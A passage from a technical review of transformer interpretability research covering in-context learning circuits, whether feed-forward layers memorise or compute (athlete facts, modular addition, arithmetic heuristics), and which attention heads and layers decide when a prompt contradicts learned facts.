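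Kapl and colleagues also show why the difference in loss between two positions can mislead: it cancels any damage that is the same at both. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from removing function vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model, removing function vector heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more than removing induction heads did, but most of this harm doesn't show up in the difference.

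### A circuit that matches classes and copies labels

Copying has a larger role when the answer is in the prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an invented label. For example, descriptions of pleasant evenings might be labeled "foo" and descriptions of bad meals "bar". After "I would not go back to that place", the model should answer "bar". The model can't have learned which label to use in training, because the labels are arbitrary. Plain induction doesn't help either, because it would match the last arrow with all the earlier arrows and promote both labels.

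In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found a circuit that solves this problem:

1. About twenty heads in the middle of the model attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class at the label. The vector at "bar" then encodes both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model represents the class of the new sentence. Two heads supply a large part of this.
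3. About ninety heads in later blocks compare the new sentence's class with the class at each label, and copy the labels that match.

Gao and Gao describe the heads in the last step as induction heads "keyed on a class". The parallel with the basic induction circuit is close:

| | Basic induction | Circuit in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier head writes | The previous token ("Aunt", at "Sally") | The class of the previous sentence (complaint, at "bar") |
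| A later head matches this with | The current token | The class of the new sentence |
| The later head copies | The token it attends to ("Sally") | The token it attends to ("bar") |

They tested the account with pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, and measured the model's preference for the right label as the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout reversed the preference, and the attention values at the labels in blocks 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of this effect. Replacing one sentence with one from the other class, without changing its label, reduced the preference by 2.87 nats, of which the attention keys at the labels accounted for 2.35. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. So the model uses the class to decide where to attend and then copies the label, as the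 circuit requires.

On new prompts, removing twenty of the class-matching heads reduced the preference by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same blocks changed it by 0.02 nats. The largest direct contribution from any single head was 0.2 nats, so the preference must come from many heads added together.

Two more groups of heads control the copying. Sixteen early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. Their signal helps draw the class-matching heads' attention away from the first token of the prompt, where it otherwise tends to go. With one example per class, when no label repeated, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six examples per class. Another 24 heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the class-matching heads' tendency to favour recent examples.

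Gao and Gao found the same basic steps in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, though the heads and some details differ. This is good evidence for a broader copying view, in which heads can match on any feature that earlier layers have computed. The model generalises to a sentence it has never seen, but its last step is still to find a position in the prompt and copy what is there. The heads that match rhymes and related words in Claude Haiku 3.5 also fit this view.

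However, the evidence covers a narrow kind of task. The tests used two classes, short sentences, and at most twelve examples, and the answer was always in the prompt. When the answer is absent, as in "big:", the heads can copy at most a description of the task.

A researcher could test this by separately removing the class-matching heads and the function vector heads from the same model, then measuring its performance on tasks with and without the answer in the prompt. If the broader copying view is right, removing the class-matching heads should mainly hurt tasks with the answer in the prompt, and removing the function vector heads should mainly hurt the others. A second test could let the function vector heads attend to only one example answer at a time. If the output from a single answer is enough to make the model perform the task, earlier layers had already assembled the task description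 and the heads only moved it. If the model needs the sum over many examples, the heads help to work out what the task is.

### What feed-forward layers contribute to copying

Only attention moves information between positions, so any learning from the prompt needs it. But attention alone may not be enough. The circuit in Qwen3-4B, for example, can match one complaint with another only if some part of the model has identified both as complaints.

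Gao and Gao found rules that the model could not learn from any number of examples, such as one based on the third letter of a word. When they wrote the missing class into the vectors at the labels by hand, accuracy on such rules rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use a class once it was there. They also set the weights of a three-layer attention-only model by hand, and it reproduced the matching and copying. But they included the class of each sentence in the model's input, so the model never had to work out whether a sentence was a complaint.

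In the trained model, feed-forward layers probably do some of that recognition. Removing all but the late ones reduced the preference for the right label by 1.1 nats when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Their role after the copying is less clear. When Gao and Gao added up direct contributions, those of the late feed-forward layers counted slightly against the right label. In another test, about 40% of the class-matching heads' effect on the answer passed through those layers.

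Feed-forward layers matter even for simple copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small models on a synthetic task of continuing a repeated sequence. In Pythia-70m, zeroing the strongest induction head lowered the in-context learning score by 1.41, while zeroing the feed-forward layer in the same block lowered it by 2.16. In general, removing the feed-forward layer had an effect comparable to or larger than removing the head. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than feed-forward layers.

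These numbers don't show the opposite. A feed-forward layer in Pythia-70m has 16 times as many weights as one attention head, so removing it is a much larger intervention. Saldaña Ulloa also compared the head with 24 random heads, and a similar control for the feed-forward layer would have to show that it matters more for copying than other feed-forward layers do. In Pythia models, the two layers of a block run in parallel on the same input, so the feed-forward layer can't have been processing the output of the induction head in the same block. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by preparing input for later heads.

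Removing a single head can also understate what attention does, because a feed-forward mechanism that uses two heads might still work reasonably well with one, as Olsson and colleagues point out.

### Two ways to learn from a sequence

A much smaller model shows more clearly what feed-forward layers can add. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-block model on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The chains had the same ten possible states, but each had its own table of probabilities.

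A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can use what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use its memorized table for that chain. Gibson and colleagues found that their model learned one or the other, depending on the number of training chains and the length of training. They traced each circuit by ablating one connection between layers at a time.

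The circuit for new chains is a version of induction that averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state. In the trained model, the queries, attention keys and attention values for the matching step came mainly through the first feed-forward layer. Gibson and colleagues note that an induction head doesn't need this feed-forward step, and a simplified model with attention alone learned the same solution.

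The circuit for familiar chains needs feed-forward layers. The first block encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the second feed-forward layer turns the average and the current state into a prediction.

The encoding of each pair of consecutive states has to be nonlinear. Consider the repeating sequences xyxyxyxy and xxyyxxyy. Both contain x and y equally often, but y always follows x in the first and only about half the time in the second. If the code for a pair were a vector for the earlier state plus a vector for the later one, the average over pairs would be nearly the same for both sequences, because it would depend almost entirely on how often each state occurs. A nonlinear layer can give the pair xy its own code, so that the average also reflects how often y follows x.

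Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into a sequence from another. The model's predictions then followed the first chain's table. Like a function vector, the averaged vector identifies the task, and a later feed-forward layer uses it to produce the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in models that memorised random bits.

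Attention alone can repeat a pattern from the prompt, but recognising a familiar task and carrying it out can also require feed-forward layers. Few-shot prompts for large language models may involve both processes, which could explain why the dispute has been hard to settle.

### The prompt as a change to feed-forward weights

A mathematical result seems to give feed-forward layers an even larger role. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any given question, the examples in a prompt affect a block's output exactly as a small change to its feed-forward weights would.

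Let z₀ be the vector that enters the feed-forward layer at the last token when the prompt contains only the question. Let z be the same vector when the examples come first, and let δ = z − z₀ be the difference that the examples make through attention. The goal is to find a change ΔW to the input matrix W_in that has the same effect on the neurons as the examples:

(W_in + ΔW) z₀ = W_in z

Subtracting W_in z₀ from both sides gives ΔW z₀ = W_in δ. The smallest matrix that satisfies this is

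ΔW = (W_in δ) z₀ᵀ / (z₀ᵀ z₀)

Multiplying it by z₀ cancels the denominator and leaves W_in δ, as required. Like a ROME edit, ΔW has rank one.

For example, let W_in be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, z₀ = (2, 0) and z = (2, 2). Then δ = (0, 2) and

ΔW = [0  0; 1  0]

The changed matrix turns (2, 0) into (2, 2), which is what the original matrix would have returned with the examples in the prompt.

The residual stream also carries z past the feed-forward layer, so a second correction adds δ to the layer's output constant b_out, which makes the whole block's output identical. Repeating both corrections in every block extends the result to the full model. In a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

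Dherin and colleagues point out that this likeness to model editing may explain why rank-one edits work. But an identity of this kind explains very little about how a model learns from its prompt. By their own account, the model never computes ΔW. The identity holds for any weights, including random ones before training, and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. Other changes to the weights would also satisfy it.

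In the extreme case where W_out is zero, the feed-forward layer adds only a constant and attention does all the learning. The formula still gives a ΔW, usually not zero, even though changing W_in can't affect the output and the correction to b_out accounts for the prompt's whole effect. So we can't conclude from the existence of ΔW that feed-forward layers take part in the learning.

The change also depends on the question. In the example above, ΔW has no effect on a question whose vector is (0, 2), because that vector is at right angles to z₀. If the examples matter for that question too, it needs a different ΔW. Ordinary training, by contrast, produces a single set of weights that is used for all questions.

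Dherin and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that go beyond the algebra, both from models trained on linear regression. The implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from actually training the feed-forward weights on the examples. In a one-block model, they also fitted a fixed ΔW to as many as 100 questions, and it came close to reproducing the effect of the examples on new questions. If a fixed change also worked in a language model, that would be more informative, because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

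A more direct test of whether attention is enough would use two prompts whose examples imply different answers. A researcher would run the model on the first prompt while holding its feed-forward outputs at their values from the second. If the answer still follows the first prompt's examples, the model can learn from them through attention alone. The researcher should do this separately at the examples and at the last token, because feed-forward layers could help classify the examples or carry out the task. The model should still be able to repeat nonsense tokens in both versions of the test. With arbitrary labels, the answer may depend on the feed-forward outputs at the examples, where the model has to recognise each sentence's class. For "big:", the answer should depend on the feed-forward outputs at the last token, where the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

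## Whether feed-forward layers look things up or compute

A feed-forward layer that helps turn "big" into "small" might retrieve a stored pair of opposites, or it might apply a rule that also works for other words. The key–value formula fits both cases because it describes any feed-forward layer. The layer's behavior on inputs that did not occur in training is better evidence of which one it does.

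In a pure lookup, each input pattern has its own stored entry, and knowing some entries doesn't help with the rest. In a computation, a rule learned from some inputs gives the right output for others. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) divide tasks in much the same way in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help a model work out Donovan Mitchell's team, so it has to memorise both. Many tasks fall in between. Adding "s" gives most English plurals, but a model still has to memorise exceptions such as "children".

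### Athletes and their sports

The Google DeepMind team studied a task close to pure memorisation, naming the sport an athlete played. Pythia-2.8b could do this for about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, most of whose names give little hint of the sport.

The team first cut the model down to the parts that mattered for identifying an athlete's sport. When a name has two tokens, early attention heads bring the first name to the position of the surname, where the residual stream contains roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each name. Five feed-forward layers (numbers 2 to 6, counting from zero) turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. These layers have about 50,000 neurons and gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

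Feed-forward layers must do something nonlinear, because a linear layer can't give an output specific to one combination of first name and surname. If it gave Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan high scores for basketball, it would also have to give a high score to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A single neuron can avoid this by computing ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

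The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons do this side by side, each recognising certain full names directly from the tokens and adding everything the model knows about those people. Google DeepMind's tests contradicted it in three ways:

- Replacing the signal that passes from one of the five layers to another with its average made the model clearly worse, which suggests that the layers build on one another's output.
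- The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- Many neurons that directly influenced the answer responded more strongly to a full name than to its two halves separately. Typically, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron's own nonlinear function. Earlier layers had already combined the names.

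The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that the first few layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to every other name's, and later layers attach the sport. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the scrambling layers contain no knowledge of athletes. But a classifier could already predict the sport from the early layers better than chance, and known full names produced larger outputs than unknown combinations of the same first and last names. The early layers did break up the simple sum of the first and last names, so a weaker version may be right, though the team found it very hard to falsify.

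They also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal written by earlier layers. When the researchers removed the directions that carry this signal from its input weights, it still separated the players 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify that signal. On Wikipedia text, it responded to unrelated things such as the word "External" in "External Links".

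The team never found an understandable explanation of how the neurons store each athlete's sport, and they argue that none may exist. A model that learns a rule needs intermediate results, which a researcher may be able to recognise. In pure memorisation, nothing general connects the athletes who share a sport, so the best description of a neuron's activation may be a list such as "3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge".

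This explains the failure well, but a failed search can't confirm it, because the team left many other possible arrangements untested. The result may also be specific to Pythia, since the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B look much more like single neurons that recognise a name. A lookup can also be readable if someone designs it. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts.

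### Modular addition

The clearest case of a feed-forward layer that computes comes from a toy task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer with one block and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, so the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

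The model adds numbers as angles, as one can on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The model's clock has 113 positions and several hands that turn at different speeds.

For each speed k, let w = 2πk/113. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of wa and wb for the two inputs a and b. The attention and feed-forward layers then multiply these waves together to get

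cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights use these two results to score every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. With only one speed, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The model uses five speeds (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 in total, while the right one scores 5.

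The feed-forward neurons fit this account closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that correspond to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the model's loss fell by 77%. When they removed the ten directions through which the output weights read these waves, the model did worse than random guessing.

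For roughly the first 1,400 passes of training, the same network acted as a lookup table, memorising the training pairs without using the five speeds. It then gradually built the wave circuit, but accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not learn the rule. So a layer's form doesn't determine whether it looks things up or computes.

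The method doesn't require attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a purely feed-forward network that learns the task with neurons that are each tuned to a single speed, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities in the feed-forward layers of an image model. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. All of these networks learned little besides modular addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic alongside many other things.

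### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Attention and feed-forward layers have their usual roles here, but the answer doesn't have to be a stored fact.

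About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of them respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, an operand is even or falls within a certain range.

Several neurons can together pick out the answer to 226 − 68 even if no single neuron stores it. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, a second does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 155 to 165. Then the correct answer, 158, scores 3 and every other number scores at most 2.

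Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Using hand-defined pattern types, they classified 91% of the important neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because they matched a given prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics also explain some of the mistakes. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had plenty of matching neurons, but these gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

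By the two criteria, the addition circuit mixes lookup and computation. Each neuron works like one entry in a memory. But the circuit uses only about 3,200 neurons in the later layers, and there are about half a million possible additions with a result of at most 1,000, so each neuron has to contribute to many sums. It is less certain whether the model can answer sums that were absent from its training text, because Nikankin and colleagues did not check which sums the text included. Training a model on text with certain sums removed would test this more directly.

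Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the features it uses for addition act as small lookup tables. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It would help with both 36 + 59 and 126 + 489. Because this feature gives only the last digit, the model needs to combine it with an estimate of the sum's size. If other features place 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

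*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that these features belong to a more interpretable network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers, and are not the model's own neurons. That network might use a table for something the original layers do in another way. But Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons directly and also found simple patterns whose effects add up, which makes the general picture more credible.

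### Whether a large enough table is a computation

One could reply that the distinction is empty, because a complete table of sums gives the same answers as a program that adds. The Google DeepMind team similarly points out that, for any finite set of inputs, we can list a neuron's activation on each one, and the layer's output is a sum of such lists. This is also true of a network that has learned a general rule.

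We can describe every feed-forward layer as a lookup table, but that doesn't mean training filled in the table one entry at a time. A table containing only the training pairs for modular addition would be right on 30% of all pairs, and guessing the rest would raise that to about 31%. The trained network was right on nearly all pairs, so something other than memorisation must have supplied most of the table's entries.

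Small tables can be parts of a computation, so a single neuron can look something up while the layers together compute. For example, people adding on paper compute by repeatedly using memorised sums of single digits. A table that gives the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers has 100 entries and works for whole numbers of any length, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries and doesn't cover numbers from 100 up.

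This helps less with the athletes, because no small set of reusable entries gives the sports of 1,500 people, apart from weak clues in some of their names. The strong memory view therefore fits such facts well, but it describes arithmetic only at the level of single neurons.

### How feed-forward layers change the mix of context

Attention has already mixed several tokens into the vector at each position, so a feed-forward layer can change how much each of them counts there. If "Space" and "Needle" contribute in different directions, the output of a neuron that responds only to the "Space" direction depends entirely on "Space", even if "Space" contributed little to the vector.

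Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this effect, mainly in BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They ranked the tokens' contributions before and after each feed-forward layer and scored the change as one minus the correlation between the two rankings, so 0 means no change. The average score was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2.

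The layers often strengthened links between tokens that belong together, such as the two halves of "beginning", or "soap" and "opera". This could be lookup, since recognising "soap opera" as a unit is much like recognising an athlete's full name. Frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern, however, because in BERT the links that grew most were only slightly more likely to be between words that often occur together (correlations of 0.06 to 0.14).

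The next two steps undo much of this change. In most blocks, the residual stream vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output that the model adds to it, so the old mixture dominates. Normalisation then shrinks a few unusually large entries of the vector, which carry most of the effect. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries that normalisation scales down most, the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. They suggest that some of this processing is redundant. An analysis of a feed-forward layer's output alone can therefore overstate how much of its effect reaches the next block.

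### Neurons that weaken what they detect

Some neurons in gated models weaken the signal that activates them, which one wouldn't expect if they only stored facts. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* found that in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, neurons in the early and middle blocks tended to strengthen the signal that activates them, while neurons in the last blocks tended to weaken it. The paper suggests that the strengthening neurons help to enrich the subject in factual recall. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" would look like a strengthening neuron, because the two vectors are probably similar. The baseball neuron in Pythia is also a strengthening neuron, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 between its input and output weights.

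In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) got a very different result for models without gates. They trained models with up to 405 million parameters and took the dot product of each neuron's output weights with the direction that activates it on real text. Before training, about half of these products were negative. After training, 83.2% were negative in the largest models, so most neurons weakened what they detected.

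For example, a ReLU neuron might have input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−0.5, 0.8). If the residual stream is (2, 0), the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds (−1, 1.6) to the stream, giving (1, 1.6). This halves the first entry, which activated the neuron, and raises the second from 0 to 1.6.

If the first entry meant "Space Needle" and the second "Seattle", this would still be a lookup, though one that removes part of its cue. A negative product is therefore compatible with storing facts, but the memory view gives no reason to expect that five out of six neurons would have one. The effect is also slight for most neurons. In each block, between 133 and 471 of the 4,096 neurons accounted for half of the sum of the squared products.

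The two papers' results differ most in the early blocks. In the smaller models that Oh and colleagues trained, strengthening neurons were rare in the early blocks and became more common towards the last ones, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the gated models. Gates, model size or the way of measuring could explain the difference. Oh and colleagues also cite *Weakening neurons*, a 2026 paper by Gerstner and colleagues that sorts the neurons of gated models into strengthening and weakening ones. The phrase "outsize influence" in its subtitle refers to the weakening neurons.

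Another of their experiments supports the idea that a stored key and its stored value belong together. Partway through training, they shuffled the output weights among neurons, then resumed training. Each neuron's input weights hardly changed, while its output weights moved towards those paired with the same input weights in an undisturbed run. After the first three of the four shuffles, however, the loss recovered fully when the cosine similarity between the two sets of output weights had reached only about 0.5, so quite different pairings can work equally well.

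Oh and colleagues examined what every neuron in their largest models does when it is active. Only about one in twelve changed the next-token scores substantially, and most of these were in the last quarter of the blocks. About seven in ten instead weakened what they had detected and influenced the input of later feed-forward layers. Reading a stored value as a list of words therefore reveals little about most neurons in these models. Their outputs could be facts for later layers to use, as with entity cells, or intermediate results of a computation. The sign of the dot product doesn't show which.

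## Which layers decide when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge

When a prompt contains the statement "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital, a model will answer "London" if it copies from the prompt and "Warsaw" if it recalls what it learned in training. Such prompts therefore test the two views more directly than ordinary factual prompts, where it can be hard to tell whether a layer that promotes the right answer is copying or recalling it.

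Since each logit is a sum of contributions from every layer, so is the difference between two logits. Leaving out the embedding's own small contribution,

logit(London) − logit(Warsaw) = Σ attention contributions + Σ feed-forward contributions

If attention only copies from the prompt and feed-forward layers supply learned knowledge, the attention terms should be positive and the feed-forward terms negative.

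### One head that changes the answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired about 250 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, each with a false capital. Pythia-1.4b gave the prompt's answer 26% of the time and the learned answer 43% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads added to the logits of the two cities. Some heads consistently favoured the prompt's city, as the simple prediction requires, but others favoured the learned one. They chose the most effective head of each kind, an "in-context head" and a "memory head", and multiplied each head's attention values by a constant.

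Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised prompt answers to 86.2% and cut learned answers to 4%. As with the entity cells, the negative multiplier is a larger change than removal. Turning the memory head up raised learned answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough to make the model favor learned answers, because feed-forward layers hold the facts.

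The memory head also seems to specialise in geography. Its OV matrix writes most strongly in directions that largely correspond to words about places. When the researchers applied the same multipliers to facts from many domains, the model gave both the prompt's answer and the learned answer less often, and gave more invalid answers.

### Attention and feed-forward contributions by depth

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured both sums directly in the smallest GPT-2. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model chose the prompt's answer 96% of the time.

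The first five blocks contributed almost nothing to the difference between the two logits at the last position. In later blocks, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that single attention layers shifted this difference towards the prompt's answer by up to about 1.3, and single feed-forward layers by up to about 0.7. So some feed-forward layers pushed towards the prompt's answer, contrary to the simple prediction.

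Two attention heads in the last two blocks did the most to counter the false answer, accounting for almost 70% of the negative contributions that Ortu and colleagues found among the heads. Both attended mainly to "Google", the false answer, and lowered its logit without promoting "Apple", the true one. If "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" 14, a head that subtracts 2 from "Google" leaves "Apple" with the higher logit, even if the head contains no information about who developed the iPhone. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

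Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts even without the false statement, so many of the prompts didn't test a conflict with learned knowledge. The main results held after they corrected this. But more than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. This weakens the evidence that GPT-2 recalled the true answer at the subject's name, because it could have taken the answer from the name itself.

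A few heads also had much less control in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured the prompt's answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%.

### Both answers pass through attention

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced where the heads get the learned answer and the prompt's answer. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, using questions about capitals and prompts that stated a false one. They blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was giving the learned answer, blocking attention to the false capital made the learned answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. Attention therefore brings the learned answer to the last position from the country's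 name, and the prompt's answer from the false capital.

Even when a model gives the answer it learned in training, it sometimes copies that answer from the prompt. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one statement with a country's true capital and another with a false one, and it answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. In these cases it mostly copied it from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name.

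The simple prediction is therefore wrong about which layers write the two answers at the last position, but it could still be right about which layers store the learned answer. Like the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, a memory head may read "Warsaw" from what early feed-forward layers wrote at "Poland", or it may supply it from its own OV matrix. Jin and colleagues found that zeroing early feed-forward layers strongly affected the model's prediction, but this fits both explanations, since those layers may only help identify the country.

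Experiments that change only attention heads can't establish which layers determine the answer when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicts between facts that a model learned in training, acknowledges this limitation in its own interventions.

### Heads that switch sides

Jin and colleagues proposed that memory heads and context heads have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles depend on how the prompt presents the false fact. They compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph that supported the same false claim. They then removed individual heads from a small Gemma model and measured how the probability of each answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the prompt's answer after a single sentence, with the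 changes in percentage points:

| Head removed | Prompt's answer, after a sentence | Prompt's answer, after a paragraph | Learned answer, after a sentence | Learned answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

After a single sentence, all four heads supported the learned answer. After a paragraph, the last two supported the prompt's answer instead.

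Whole layers seemed to switch too. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward layer made the learned answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely after a misleading paragraph. General damage to the model may explain part of this. Gemma named the right capital 94.1% of the time without a conflict and 1.1% of the time after a misleading paragraph, so damage could do little except lower the first figure and raise the second. Damage is a weaker explanation for the two heads that switched, because removing the other two heads had an effect in the same direction in both conditions.

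The effects of removing several heads are not additive either. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the learned answer. After a misleading paragraph, that probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three, and only 0.14 without the top ten.

A two-layer model with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers shows how this can happen. The two heads form an induction circuit, but the second head's OV matrix also stores facts. If this head's attention scores for the prompt's answer and the known subject are s₁ and s₂, and its OV matrix writes the corresponding answers with strengths w₁ and w₂, the model gives the prompt's answer when

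e^s₁ · w₁ > e^s₂ · w₂

With s₁ = 3, s₂ = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the two sides are 20.1 and 14.8, so the model gives the prompt's answer. Removing the first head breaks the induction circuit. If s₁ then falls to 0, the left side falls to 1 and the model gives the learned answer. Removing the second head as well would be a mistake, because it is now the source of the learned answer.

Li and colleagues proved that training can produce such a second head in a simplified version of this model. That version has no feed-forward layers and has to store its facts elsewhere, so the proof doesn't show that Gemma's heads store facts.

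They also avoided the interference between interventions by saving the outputs of selected heads in one run and adding scaled copies in a second run. Across six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma's accuracy after misleading paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to its 78.1% without a conflict. Changing a few heads can therefore restore most of the learned answers, regardless of where the model stores them.

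### Which facts and prompts favour each answer

If heads change roles with the prompt, the balance between the two answers should also depend on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this on 31 models and six kinds of fact. Larger models tended to give the learned answer more often, as Yu and colleagues had found. Models also tended to give it more often for countries that are mentioned more frequently, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

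GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors, even when the prompt didn't contradict the facts. When these models follow a contradictory prompt, they have no learned answer for it to override.

The wording of the question often mattered more than which fact it asked about. Qwen3-14B never preferred the learned capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same phrase about another country. Dotsinski and colleagues had found that wording also mattered in the smallest GPT-2 model, where asking a question instead of repeating the false sentence raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%.

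Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the false statement and the text around it:

- A coherent paragraph in support of the false claim made the prompt's answer more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.
- Stating the false claim twice made every Pythia model choose the prompt's answer 85 to 97% of the time.
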